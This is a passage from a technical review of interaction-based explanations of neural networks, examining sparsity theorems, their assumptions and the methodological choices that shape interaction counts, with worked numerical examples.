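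| Method | What a variable receives | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Its own effect and an equal share of each interaction it belongs to | None under the three rules below |
| Integrated Gradients | Its own effect and a share of each interaction that depends on the powers | None under the three rules below |
| Occlusion of single variables | Its own effect and the whole of each interaction it belongs to | Counts interactions more than once |
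| Occlusion of image patches | Every effect that involves any pixel in its patch | Credits pixels with effects they have no part in |
| Gradient × Input | Only the straight-line part of its own effect | Leaves out interactions |

Deng and colleagues judge the methods by three rules. A variable should receive all of its own effect, an interaction should be divided only among the variables in it, and those shares should add up to the whole interaction. Occlusion scores a word by how far the output falls when that word is masked. In "not bad film", it gives 5 to "not", 3 to "bad" and 0.5 to "film". These scores add up to 8.5, although the output is only 2.5, because "not" and "bad" each receive the full interaction of 6 between them.

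This verdict depends on describing the output with AND interactions. Each word's occlusion score equals its own OR effect, so with OR interactions, occlusion counts each word's own effect in full but omits the pair's effect of −6. The Shapley value is the same whether it is computed from the AND effects or the OR effects.

The Taylor expansion also requires a smooth network, but the common ReLU networks have kinks. Deng and colleagues suggest studying networks with softplus units, a smooth approximation to ReLU. The results for the Shapley value and occlusion hold without this substitution because they follow from exact matching alone.

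### What an exact match shows about a network

The proof of exact matching uses only a table with one number for each of the 2^n sets, not the network's layers, weights or training. The match therefore holds even for random numbers, where there is nothing to explain. For example, we can replace the eight outputs for "not bad film" with rolls of a die, in the order of the original table: 4, 1, 6, 3, 2, 5, 1, 6. The interactions are then −3, 2 and −1 for the single words, −1, 5 and −4 for the pairs, and 4 for all three words. Adding them all to the first roll gives 6, which is the last roll. The other rolls match too.

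Interactions would also reproduce an untrained network's output perfectly. Randomizing the weights, as in Adebayo and colleagues' test, would change the individual interactions but leave the matching error at zero. A perfect match is therefore no evidence that training has produced anything resembling an interaction. The version with a tolerance has the same weakness, since some list of effects always satisfies it.

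Unlike the invented film classifier, the dice have no interactions that are zero. In a table of independent random numbers, interactions among many variables also tend to be the largest. An interaction of ten variables adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so its typical size is 32 times the standard deviation of a single output. Finding only a few large effects in a trained network would therefore distinguish it from a table of random numbers, which exact matching does not do.

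This matters for a comparison that Ren, Li and colleagues present as evidence of faithfulness. They used several methods to explain a five-layer network trained on census data to predict income. For each method, they took the scores of all the sets within S as a prediction of v(S), and averaged the squared error over all masked inputs:

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_{S\subseteq N}\Big[\Big(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S}w(T)\Big)^2\Big]$$

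Here w(T) is the score that the method gives to the set T. Attributions have scores only for single variables.

| Explanation | Error ρ (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| All AND interactions | 8.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Shapley-Taylor index, up to pairs | 34.7 |
| Shapley-Taylor index, up to triples | 41.0 |
| Shapley values | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 638.7 |
| Shapley interaction index | 2,726.1 |

The error for AND interactions is zero in theory, and the tiny remainder is what computer rounding would produce. Interactions were bound to fit better than Shapley values because the full set has 2^n adjustable numbers to fit 2^n outputs, whereas the Shapley values have only n. In "not bad film", the Shapley values of 2, 0 and 0.5 give an average squared error of 4.5 because three scores cannot express the interaction between "not" and "bad".

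The error formula also puts Shapley values at a disadvantage. They add up to v(N) − v(∅), but the formula compares their sums with v(S) without adding v(∅) back. The AND interactions avoid this because they include v(∅) as the effect of the empty set. Even for a network with no interactions, Shapley values would have an error of v(∅)² on every masked input. Some of the 55.6 may come from this missing constant.

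Ren, Li and colleagues add that the theorem allows interactions to predict outputs on randomly masked inputs, but computing the full set of interactions already uses all those outputs. A fairer test would give each method the same number of scores, or measure the error on masked inputs not used in the computation.

Members of the same research group have raised this doubt themselves. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, warn that the interaction effect may be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the sum come out right. They argue that if a network has really learned these patterns as concepts, its interactions should pass four further tests:

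- A few interactions should account for the output on an input.
- The same interactions should be salient on different inputs of the same category.
- Different networks trained for the same task should share many salient interactions.
- A given interaction should usually push the output in the same direction, for or against the category, wherever it is salient.

Unlike exact matching, a network can fail these tests. Li and Zhang trained networks to determine location from wireless signal strength and replaced some of the training labels with random ones. As the share of random labels grew, the networks' interactions transferred less well between inputs and became less consistent in direction, yet they still added up to the output. The interactions did transfer on most of the ordinary tasks Li and Zhang tried, but there was no theoretical proof that they must.

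Passing the tests on transfer would show that the interactions are more than noise, but not that they are the network's own units of computation. Networks with similar outputs on all masked inputs will have similar AND interactions, OR interactions and Shapley values, even if they work differently inside. AND interactions would be special only if they transferred better, or required fewer terms, than other descriptions of the same outputs.

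## Theory: when only a few interactions are large

Interactions are useful as an explanation only if most of them are close to zero. Ren, Gao and colleagues try to prove this for any network that meets three assumptions about how its output changes under masking. None of the assumptions concerns architecture or weights, so the result would apply to both a small table classifier and a large language model. The proof limits the net effect of all interactions of the same order, then uses that limit to derive a count of the large interactions. The limit is weaker than it looks, and the count depends on a quantity that the assumptions do not constrain.

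### Three assumptions about masking

The assumptions mostly concern averages. Let ū(m) be the average gain with m variables present, meaning the output v(S) minus the output on the fully masked input, averaged over all sets S of m variables:

$$\bar u^{(m)}=\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\big[v(S)-v(\varnothing)\big]$$

- The order limit: every interaction among more than M variables is zero, where M is smaller than n.
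- Monotonicity: the average gain never falls as more variables are present, so ū(m′) ≤ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.
- The power floor: masking does not reduce the average gain too quickly. For some positive constant p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

Ren, Gao and colleagues defend the order limit by pointing out that an AND interaction among 100 variables would vanish if any one were masked. A network that relied on such a pattern would probably be overfitting. They also give a stronger condition, that all the network's derivatives above order M are zero. This implies the order limit because, in a Taylor expansion, an interaction among k variables contains only terms of degree k or higher. The proof needs only the order limit, which also makes sense for ReLU networks.

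Monotonicity is defined on averages because adding a single variable can easily lower the output. Ren, Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a function of five variables, two of which have no effect. The average gain still rises, from 1 with two variables present to 1.9 with three (they print 1.8 because one of the ten outputs is wrong). The phrase "not bad film", however, violates monotonicity even though only four of its interactions are non-zero. Its average gain is −1.17 with one word present, −0.33 with two and 2.5 with all three.

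How much the power floor requires depends on p. With p = 1, half the variables provide on average at least half the gain, but with p = 10 they might provide only a thousandth of it. Some value of p always works if monotonicity holds and single variables have a positive average gain. The assumption fails for a network whose only effect is one AND interaction between two of its ten variables. The average gain is then zero with one variable present and 1/45 with two, so no p works. Yet no network with any interaction could be sparser, so the three assumptions are at best sufficient for sparsity, not necessary.

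### From average gains to net effects

Let A(k) be the net effect of order k, which is the sum of all interactions among exactly k variables, with their signs. Exact matching links these sums to the average gains. A given set of k variables lies inside a randomly chosen set of m variables with probability q(m,k) = C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. Therefore

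$$\bar u^{(m)}=\sum_{k=1}^{M}q(m,k)\,A^{(k)}$$

In "not bad film", the net effect is −3.5 for single words and 6 for pairs. With two words present, the formula gives ⅔ × (−3.5) + ⅓ × 6 = −0.33, which matches the value above.

The other two assumptions now limit the left-hand side. Setting m′ = 1 in the power floor gives ū(m) ≤ m^p ū(1), and monotonicity gives ū(m) ≥ ū(0) = 0. The result is

$$0\le\sum_{k=1}^{M}q(m,k)\,A^{(k)}\le m^{p}\,\bar u^{(1)}$$

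For ten variables and p = 1.2, the average gain can be at most about 16 times the average gain from a single variable.

This restricts weighted sums of the net effects, whereas the proof needs a limit on each A(k) separately. Ren, Gao and colleagues divide A(k) by ū(1), write the result in base n, and merge the leading digits into one term:

$$A^{(k)}=\big(\lambda^{(k)}n^{p+\delta}+\text{lower powers of }n\big)\,\bar u^{(1)},\qquad |\lambda^{(k)}|\le 1$$

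Any number takes this form if δ is large enough, so the theorem has content only to the extent that it limits δ. To find a limit, they put the expression back into the inequality above at one value m₀. When λ is positive, and ignoring the lower powers, this gives

$$\delta\le\log_n\frac{1}{\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\sum_{k=1}^{M}q(m_0,k)\,\lambda^{(k)}$$

They prove that some choice of m₀ makes λ different from zero. But λ can still be tiny, and δ can then be large.

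An OR relation among nine of ten variables shows that this happens. The output is 1 if at least one of the nine is present and 0 otherwise, and the tenth variable has no effect. No interaction involves all ten variables, so the order limit holds with M = 9. The average gain is 0.9 with one variable present and 1 with two or more, so monotonicity holds, and so does the power floor with p as low as 0.16. Yet there are 511 AND interactions, each +1 or −1. The net effects of orders 1 to 9 are 9, −36, 84, −126, 126, −84, 36, −9 and 1. They largely cancel, adding up to 1, and the average gains reflect only what is left after the orders cancel.

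In this example, λ is 1/126 and the exponent p + δ is about 2.1. For an OR of nineteen out of twenty variables, the exponent is about 3.8 and there are 524,287 interactions. A bound of order n^(p+δ) is therefore polynomial only if δ does not grow with n.

A small M prevents this, because the formula for ū(m) is a polynomial of degree M in m, and a low-degree polynomial with huge coefficients cannot stay within narrow limits at many points. For a fixed M, the net effects therefore grow no faster than n^p times a constant that rises steeply with M. So the theorem is informative if, say, M is 3 and n is 50, but nearly uninformative if M is n − 1.

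### From net effects to a count

A limit on the net effect does not limit the number of interactions, because positive and negative effects can cancel within an order too. Ren, Gao and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio:

$$\eta^{(k)}=\frac{\sum_{|S|=k}I(S)}{\sum_{|S|=k}|I(S)|}$$

It is 1 or −1 when all effects of order k have the same sign, and 0 when they cancel completely.

Let τ be the threshold for a salient interaction and R(k) the number of salient interactions of order k. Each of them contributes at least τ to the total absolute effect, so

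$$R^{(k)}\le\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{|S|=k}|I(S)|=\frac{|A^{(k)}|}{\tau\,|\eta^{(k)}|}$$

The inequality follows from counting and holds for any list of numbers. If a group of people has 100 coins between them, at most 20 can have five or more. The equality only restates the definition of η. The assumptions about masking enter through A(k), and they do not limit cancellation.

For "not bad film" with τ = 0.3, the bound is 4.5/0.3 = 15 salient single words and 6/0.3 = 20 salient pairs. The phrase has only three salient single words and one salient pair.

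Suppose that each of ten variables adds 1 to the output by itself. Of the 252 sets of five variables, half have an interaction of +1 and half have an interaction of −1. These interactions cancel when we average over all sets of m variables, so the average gain is m. All three assumptions hold, with M = 5 and p = 1, but the network has 262 salient interactions instead of ten.

Ren, Gao and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring |η(k)| to be much larger than 1/n, and their project page states this condition with the conclusion. Some later papers leave it out. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* describes the three assumptions as sufficient for sparsity, and Lou and colleagues write that the assumptions together imply a limited number of lower-order interactions. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* gives a bound without the cancellation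 ratio, of order n^ξ/τ, where ξ describes the smoothness of the network's function. The example with 262 interactions shows that the three assumptions alone do not guarantee sparsity.

Whether real networks have this much cancellation has to be measured, and the measurement is hard to interpret. |η| would typically be about 0.05 for 252 effects of equal size with random signs, but exactly 1 if an order had only one non-zero effect. A large |η| may therefore be as much a result of sparsity as a reason for it. Calculating η also requires all the interactions of that order, which would be enough to count the salient ones directly. Checking monotonicity and p takes much less computation. Ren, Gao and colleagues suggest sampling t sets of each size, which takes about nt evaluations of the network instead of 2^n.

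*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) extends the result to OR interactions by swapping the masked and unmasked states. The order limit and monotonicity still hold after the swap. The power floor may not, because it becomes a condition on how much the average output drops when a few variables are masked compared with when many are. In an OR among ten variables, masking any nine leaves the output unchanged and masking all ten removes the whole effect, so no value of p satisfies the condition. The extension therefore needs a separate check of this assumption.

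### The checks on language models

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested their assumptions on 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with three language models that are small and old by current standards. Each model received at least 30 words and predicted the next one. Ten meaningful words in each passage served as the input variables, and the other words were never masked. The threshold τ was 5% of the largest absolute effect.

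| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that satisfy monotonicity | 89.87% | 84.52% | 87.46% |
| Average p | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Salient interactions, monotonic passages | 29.1 | 50.7 | 30.2 |
| Salient interactions, other passages | 42.7 | 79.7 | 65.9 |
| Salient interactions up to order 9 | 28.7 | 50.5 | 30.1 |
| Upper bound up to order 9 | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 |

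The power floor works well here. Ren, Gao and colleagues estimate p at roughly 0.9 to 1.5 across passages. At the mean p of 1.18, five of the ten words would on average give at least 44% of the full gain.

With M = 9 and ten variables, the order limit excludes only the interaction among all ten words, so it hardly matters. The theorem on net effects is also weakest at this setting, as the OR among nine variables shows. However, plots of interaction strength for sample passages suggest a stronger limit, with effects close to zero at high orders.

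The selection of passages favoured monotonicity. Ren, Gao and colleagues discarded passages for which the model predicted a stop word such as "the", or for which the gain on the full input was below 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. So in every remaining passage, the output was higher on the full input than on the fully masked one. This selection is reasonable if the aim is to explain confident predictions, but it means that the 85% to 90% figure does not describe text in general.

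The passages that violated monotonicity had about 1.5 to 2.2 times as many salient interactions, but still only 43 to 80 out of 1,024. Sparsity therefore doesn't depend on monotonicity in these models, and the theorem can't fully explain it. Ren, Gao and colleagues attribute the violations to insufficient training, saying that the diversity of sentences makes a language model hard to train fully. The phrase "not bad film" suggests another possible reason. A negation can reverse the effect of another word, so a model that interprets the whole phrase correctly may still give parts of it a lower score than an input with no words.

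The bounds are four to seven times the actual counts. If Ren, Gao and colleagues evaluated the formula with each passage's own net effects and cancellation ratios, the bound is the total absolute effect divided by τ. Since τ is a twentieth of the largest effect, a bound of 198 then means that the absolute effects add up to about ten times the largest one. In that case, the comparison confirms the counting inequality, which always holds, but does not test the assumptions. The same applies to a five-layer network trained on tabular data about television news, which had 54 salient interactions against a bound of 229, with τ at 10% of the largest effect.

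The number of salient interactions also varied widely between passages. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation was 52 and the mean 29, so some passages had far more salient interactions than the average in the table. Ren, Gao and colleagues also adjusted the outputs to remove noise before counting interactions. They could shift each output by up to 4% of the gain on the full input, and chose the shifts to make the absolute effects smaller. An interaction of order 5 combines 32 outputs, so the shifts could in principle change it by up to 1.28 times the full gain, although they could not be chosen separately for each interaction.

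### Monotonicity and smoothness

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a revised argument that drops the order limit and the power floor. It covers AND and OR interactions together and allows a small error ε on every masked input. Let v̄(k) be the average output with k variables present, scaled so that the output is 0 on the fully masked input and less than 1 on the full one. They keep monotonicity and add a smoothness condition:

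$$\big|\bar v^{(i+2)}-2\bar v^{(i+1)}+\bar v^{(i)}\big|\le\frac{C}{n}$$

The average benefit of one more variable may therefore change by at most C/n from one step to the next.

For the number of salient interactions, now those with an absolute effect above ε, they give the bound

$$U=\frac{M^*}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

The paper's symbol for M* is M, which is unrelated to the order limit. M* is the smallest possible sum of the absolute net effects of the AND and OR interactions of each order for which those effects reproduce every average v̄(k) to within ε. The ratio η is now a single number for each input, equal to the sum of the absolute net effects over all orders divided by the sum of all absolute effects.

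Allowing both AND and OR interactions fixes the main weakness of the earlier theorem. For the OR of nine variables, the absolute net effects of the AND interactions add up to 511, but M* is at most 1 because a single OR interaction represents the whole function.

The tolerance ε is just as important. Suppose n is 10, C is 1, and the average output rises from 0 to 1 in steps that alternate between 0.05 and 0.15. This sequence is monotonic and smooth enough to qualify. Matching it exactly with AND interactions alone would require the order-5 interactions to have a net effect of about −200. With a tolerance of 0.025, a straight line is close enough, so ten equal single-variable effects and a small constant suffice.

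The step from M* to a bound has a problem. The counting argument requires the net effects of the interactions actually extracted. If those interactions match the network's output on every masked input to within ε, they also match every average to within ε, so their absolute net effects add up to at least M*. Replacing that sum with the minimum, M*, can lower U but never raise it, so U may no longer be an upper bound. The formula is valid if the extracted interactions attain the minimum, or if η is defined as M* divided by the total absolute effect. In the second case, U is again the total absolute effect divided by the threshold. Zhang and colleagues use the same symbols for the net effects in the minimisation and in η, so it is unclear which version they intend, and they defer the derivation to a supplementary note.

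To see how large M* gets, they drew 10,000 random sequences of averages that satisfied both conditions for each combination of n, C and ε, and calculated M* for each sequence. The 95th percentile of M* was at most 7.8 for one number of variables and 108.5 for another. These results are useful, but they do not prove a bound for every sequence. One in twenty sampled sequences has an M* above the 95th percentile, and trained networks may not resemble a uniform sample. Each sequence also summarizes 2^n outputs with only n + 1 averages. The balanced interactions of +1 and −1 in the earlier example would leave every average unchanged, so only η can reflect them.

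In 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured η on real inputs, which had not been done for the earlier theorem. On language models, η averaged 0.376 and was above 0.1 for more than 96.6% of inputs. On image networks, it averaged 0.247 and was above 0.1 for more than 86.9% of inputs. For comparison, η would be about 0.07 if all 1,023 interactions among ten variables had the same size and random signs. Cancellation in these networks is usually much weaker than that, although a network with few interactions would have a high η for that reason alone.

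M* cannot be much below the output on the full input, which is close to 1 for a confident prediction. With the experiments' 2% tolerance, U is then at least 130 for a language model with average η and about 200 for an image network. Zhang and colleagues observed fewer salient interactions, with averages of 10 to 79. With M* at 7.8, U would be about 1,040 for the language model, which is half of the 2,048 possible AND and OR interactions among ten variables. With M* at 108.5, U would be about 14,400, which is most of the 16,384 possible interactions for 13 variables but less than 1% of the two million for 20. The bound therefore becomes informative mainly for longer inputs, provided that M* and 1/η grow more slowly than the number of possible interactions.

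Zhang and colleagues report that both conditions hold for most inputs. For image networks, they merged 25 blocks of an internal feature map into 13 variables so they could run the network on all 8,192 masked inputs and calculate the averages exactly.

### Outputs with many large interactions

Ren, Gao and colleagues also describe cases in which AND interactions are not sparse, the simplest being random noise. Because an interaction combines so many outputs, independent noise in each output equal to 1% of the full output grows to 5.7% at order 5 and 32% at order 10. A few unstable outputs can therefore create apparently complex patterns, which is why the noise removal described above affects the counts so much.

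An OR relation among many variables also requires many AND interactions. Their example is a network that recognises the sky from any one of many blue patches. With ten patches, the rule takes 1,023 AND interactions of +1 or −1. They reply that such a relation is a single concept, and that what remains after removing it is likely to be sparse. They also say that the case violates the order limit, but it does so only if the OR involves more than M variables. The OR among nine of ten variables satisfied the limit.

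When the output is periodic, such as the sine of the sum of the variables that are present, whether only a few interactions are large depends on how much each variable adds to the sum. If each of ten variables adds a quarter of a turn, the output cycles through 0, 1, 0 and −1 as variables are added. In this case, 768 of the 1,023 AND interactions are non-zero, and the interaction among all ten variables is −32, even though the output stays between −1 and 1.

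If each variable adds only 0.1 radians, the ten single-variable effects are 0.0998 each, and every other interaction is at most about 1% as large. At a threshold of 5%, exactly ten interactions are salient. They add up to 0.998, but the output on the full input is sin(1) = 0.841. The 1,013 interactions below the threshold add up to −0.157, almost a fifth of the output in size. The theorem of Ren, Gao and colleagues limits only the number of salient interactions, and a small number doesn't guarantee a good approximation.

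They argue in reply that a sum of so many outputs should be either exactly zero or clearly non-zero, because only an improbably elaborate network would leave a tiny remainder. But the sine example is not elaborate, and it leaves about a thousand such remainders. Their own plots also show the strength of the weaker interactions falling off roughly exponentially rather than dropping suddenly to zero. The error from leaving out the small effects has to be measured separately.

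Parity is the most extreme case. The output is 1 if an odd number of the ten variables is present and 0 otherwise. An AND interaction among k variables then has size 2^(k−1) and is positive for odd k and negative for even k. All 1,023 interactions are non-zero, and the largest in size is −512. If the threshold is 5% of the largest effect, 386 are salient. If it is 5% of the difference between the two possible outputs, all are salient. Parity also violates monotonicity, since the average gain alternates between 1 and 0 as variables are added.

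Ren, Gao and colleagues trained a three-layer network on such a task, judging whether a sequence of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones. It reached 100% accuracy on its 1,000 training sequences. The value of p was between 9.9 and 19.7, far above the 0.9 to 1.5 of the language models. The assumptions thus distinguish between tasks, which supports the view that sparsity comes from the task rather than the architecture.

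### Sparsity depends on the vocabulary

Parity is a very short rule that checks whether a count is odd. It looks complicated only because AND interactions are a poor way to express it. Ren, Gao and colleagues instead say that parity is not a typical classification task because it has no inference patterns.

The Fourier basis for functions of present and masked variables, also known as the Walsh-Hadamard basis, is an alternative:

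$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}c(T)\,(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$$

Here each set T has a coefficient c(T), which is added to the output when an even number of T's variables is present and subtracted when the number is odd. Like AND interactions, these 2^n coefficients reproduce every output exactly, and no other choice of coefficients does. For parity, the only non-zero coefficients are the constant, ½, and the coefficient of the full set, −½.

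The table compares the number of non-zero terms for four simple outputs of ten variables, not counting the constant.

| Output | AND interactions | OR interactions | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if all ten are present | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 1 if at least one is present | 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |
| 1 if an odd number is present | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 |
| The number of variables present | 10 | 10 | 10 |

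Each of the first three rules is as short as possible in one vocabulary and as long as possible in the other two. The last rule, in which the variables act independently, is equally short in all three. Using AND and OR interactions together gives short descriptions of the first two rules, but not of parity.

A threshold also affects the vocabularies differently. For the output that requires all ten variables, each Fourier term is 1/1,024 in size, so a fixed threshold of 0.05 would remove all of them. The resulting description would look perfectly sparse, and its average error over the masked inputs would be tiny. But it would miss the only non-zero output, which occurs on the full input, the one a user wants to explain.

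AND and OR plausibly suit many real tasks, because words often form phrases that lose their meaning when one word is missing, and images often contain several patches that would each be enough to identify an object. But finding 30 salient AND interactions shows only that the network's outputs are simple in this vocabulary. To show that the vocabulary is better than others, an experimenter would have to describe the same outputs in each one and compare how many terms they need for the same error, including the error on the full input.

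## How interactions are computed, and what the choices change

Even within one vocabulary, the number of large interactions depends on how a researcher produces and processes the table of outputs. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. The researcher chooses the variables and their baseline values, runs the network on every masked input, divides each output between AND and OR interactions, and keeps the effects above a threshold.

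Exact matching holds whatever the researcher chooses, so each choice needs a test of its own.

### Which variables to mask

Most inputs have far more than ten words or patches, so researchers select a few and leave the rest unmasked. Chen and colleagues use 8 to 10 variables. For film reviews, they skip words without a clear meaning, such as pronouns, and choose ten of the others at random. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose ten image patches at random. Zhang and colleagues work on a feature map, a grid of numbers that an early layer computes from the image. They divide it into 25 blocks and select the ten with the highest average activation. For language models, they pick meaningful words and phrases by hand.

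The explanation then covers only the selected variables, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The others still affect it, however. If B is the set of variables that always stay unmasked, the AND interaction the researcher obtains for a selected set S is

$$I_B(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq B} I(S\cup L)$$

Suppose the researcher masks only "bad" and "film" in "not bad film", leaving "not" unmasked. The four outputs are −1, 2, −0.5 and 2.5. The effect of "bad" is now +3 instead of −3, because it includes the interaction of 6 between "not" and "bad". That interaction is no longer listed separately, yet the remaining effects match all four outputs. This could easily happen in practice, because some common lists of words to skip include "not".

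Leaving variables unmasked can also make interactions look simpler. An AND interaction among five words appears as a pair if three of the words are never masked. An OR interaction disappears if any of its variables stays unmasked. A short list of interactions among ten blocks therefore does not show that the list for all 25 would be short.

Chen and colleagues also tested film reviews of 15 tokens, leaving no tokens as an unmasked background. They masked every combination of tokens, which gives 32,768 masked inputs per review. The salient interactions still closely matched the network's outputs.

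### What stands for absence

In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) show how a poor baseline value complicates an explanation. Their example is the function

$$f=w(x_p-2)(x_q-3)$$

for the input x_p = 3 and x_q = 4, where the output is w. With baseline values of 2 and 3, masking either variable makes the output zero, so a single AND interaction of w describes the function. If both baseline values are 1 instead, the effects are 2w for the empty set, −4w and −3w for the single variables, and 6w for the pair. They still add up to w, but the Shapley values change from w/2 each to −w and 0. Ren, Zhou and colleagues prove that, for functions of this form, m wrong baseline values can turn one interaction into as many as 2^m.

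They concluded that the best baseline is the one that produces the fewest salient interactions. Searching for it directly would take too long, so they trained baseline values to reduce the effects of low-order interactions. To compare baselines, they masked random parts of 20 images of digits and 20 small photographs and measured the total strength of the interactions that remained. They subtracted the strength in white noise and divided by the strength in the original image. A low ratio means masking removed the old interactions without creating many new ones.

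| Baseline | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values drawn to fit the unmasked parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

With zeros as the baseline, the masked digits had stronger interactions than the originals. The other standard baselines ranked differently on the two datasets, so no simple default is safe. The learned baseline did best, but this is weak evidence that it represents the absence of an input variable, because it was trained for much the same thing that the test measures.

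Ren, Li and colleagues use a more cautious version, in which the baseline starts at each variable's mean and moves by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. On 20 inputs from the television news dataset, this reduced the number of strong interactions. They call it the "safest" way to shorten an explanation, since exact matching holds for every baseline, including a bad one. The search for a baseline produces part of the measured sparsity, so a fair count needs a baseline fixed in advance.

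The choice of how to represent an absent variable can also change practical conclusions. For a network that predicts income, the learned baseline made occupation appear more influential than marital status. With SHAP's way of representing absence, marital status appeared important and occupation did not. Ren, Zhou and colleagues prefer the result from their learned baseline partly because it fits "our life experience". That reason supports what Jacovi and Goldberg call the plausibility of an explanation (how convincing it is to people), not its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning).

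### Which output to explain

Most of these studies explain log odds. For images of digits, Chen and colleagues explain the logit, the score a network gives a class before it converts all the class scores into probabilities. A researcher could also explain the probability.

The choice between log odds and probability as the output can create or remove interactions. Suppose two words each add 2 to the log odds, which start at zero. The log odds are 0 with neither word, 2 with either one and 4 with both, so the words do not interact. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, which give an interaction of 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. The second word adds less probability because the first has already brought it close to 1.

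Log odds have the opposite problem near certainty. Raising a probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the log odds, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91, so an interaction can be salient while barely changing the prediction. Logits can contain interactions that don't affect any probability. For example, a network could add the same amount to every class's logit whenever two patches appear together.

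None of the three outputs is correct for every purpose. A user who wants to know what moved a loan application across a decision boundary might reasonably choose log odds, but a count of interactions in log odds doesn't apply to probabilities.

### The number of network runs

The full table requires one run of the network for each masked input. The last column assumes a speed of 1,000 runs per second.

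| Input variables | Masked inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 12 days |

Computing AND interactions from a finished table is quick. With ten variables, it takes only 5,120 subtractions if the researcher handles one variable at a time. Fitting AND and OR interactions together takes longer. Chen and colleagues needed an average of 45 seconds per film review for a pair of BERT language models. If that time doubled with every extra variable, 20 words would take about 13 hours and 30 words about a year and a half.

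This is why studies often use ten variables, and why Zhang and colleagues did not run all 33.6 million combinations of their 25 blocks. A later section covers methods that estimate interactions from a sample of masked inputs.

### Dividing outputs between AND and OR

To use both kinds of interaction, the researcher divides the output on every masked input into two parts:

$$v_{\mathrm{AND}}(T)=\tfrac12 v(T)+\gamma_T,\qquad v_{\mathrm{OR}}(T)=\tfrac12 v(T)-\gamma_T$$

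Here γ_T can be any number, and there is one for each set T. A computer searches for the values of γ that solve

$$\min_{\gamma}\ \sum_{S\subseteq N}\Big(|I_{\mathrm{AND}}(S)|+|I_{\mathrm{OR}}(S)|\Big)$$

Minimizing the absolute values of the effects tends to make many of them exactly zero, and it is much easier than directly minimizing the number of non-zero effects.

The answer is often not unique, because AND and OR effects overlap. For two words, an AND effect and an OR effect, each of size t, together do the same as a separate effect of t for each word. Both versions add 2t when both words are present and t when only one is. A researcher can therefore add t to a pair's AND and OR effects, subtract t from both single-word effects, and leave every output unchanged. The two lists for "not bad film" in the section on exact matching differ in this way, with t = 2, and their totals are equal.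 The method can also divide a single word's effect between AND and OR in any proportion, because "at least one of these words" and "all of these words" mean the same thing for a set of one.

Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters. They analysed the same film reviews with the same network twice, starting the search from different random values of γ, and compared the 100 strongest interactions of each kind.

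| Network | Shared AND interactions | Shared OR interactions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

Two random sets of 100 interactions out of 1,024 would share about 10%, so the result for AND interactions in BERT-base is hardly better than chance. Lists of 100 probably include many tiny effects whose ranking is arbitrary, which would make the overlap lower than it is among the largest effects. But in an example sentence, even the top five interactions differed.

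Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to different local minima, meaning solutions that small adjustments cannot improve. But the objective is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. The differences must come either from searches that stopped too early, which a better search would fix, or from ties between equally good solutions, which would remain.

Their remedy is to analyse several networks together. For each set of variables, the main part of the new objective counts only the largest absolute effect across the networks. If one network has a strong interaction between two words, the others can have an interaction of up to the same strength between those words without increasing this part of the objective. A smaller penalty on all effects discourages redundant ones. For one review, two BERT networks shared 25 of their top 50 interactions with this method, compared with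 16 when they were analysed separately. The method produces more stable explanations, but it also favours agreement between networks. Evidence that networks learn the same interactions is therefore stronger when researchers extract the interactions from each network separately.

### Removing noise

As the previous section showed, noise in the outputs grows with the order of an interaction. If each output contains independent noise with variance σ², the variances add up whatever the signs:

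$$\operatorname{Var}[I(S)]=2^{|S|}\sigma^2$$

At order ten, the variance is 1,024 times that of a single output. High-order interactions are thus the least reliable part of an explanation.

The usual remedy is to let each output shift slightly, as Ren, Gao and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues allow shifts of up to 2% of the difference between the outputs on the full and fully masked inputs, while Li and Zhang suggest 5%.

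The procedure removes the part of the network's behaviour that would require many additional interactions to describe. Calling this part "noise" is misleading. A network normally gives the same output each time it receives the same masked input, so there may be no random error to remove. Chen and colleagues describe the discarded part as signals that AND and OR interactions cannot model, but these interactions can match any table of outputs exactly.

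The shifts can also shrink perfectly regular effects. In "not bad film", 5% of the output difference is 0.125. Lowering the output by this amount for every input that includes "film", and raising it by the same amount for all the others, would halve the effect of "film" from 0.5 to 0.25. A study that removes noise should therefore report the number of salient interactions before and after the removal.

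### Where to draw the line

The last choice is the threshold above which an interaction counts as salient. Chen and colleagues use the usual 5% of the largest absolute effect for the input. Cheng and colleagues use a fixed threshold, 2% of the average change in output between the full and the fully masked inputs. A relative threshold rises with the largest effect, so one very strong interaction can make an explanation look sparse. A fixed threshold avoids this, but fewer interactions pass it when the network responds weakly to an input.

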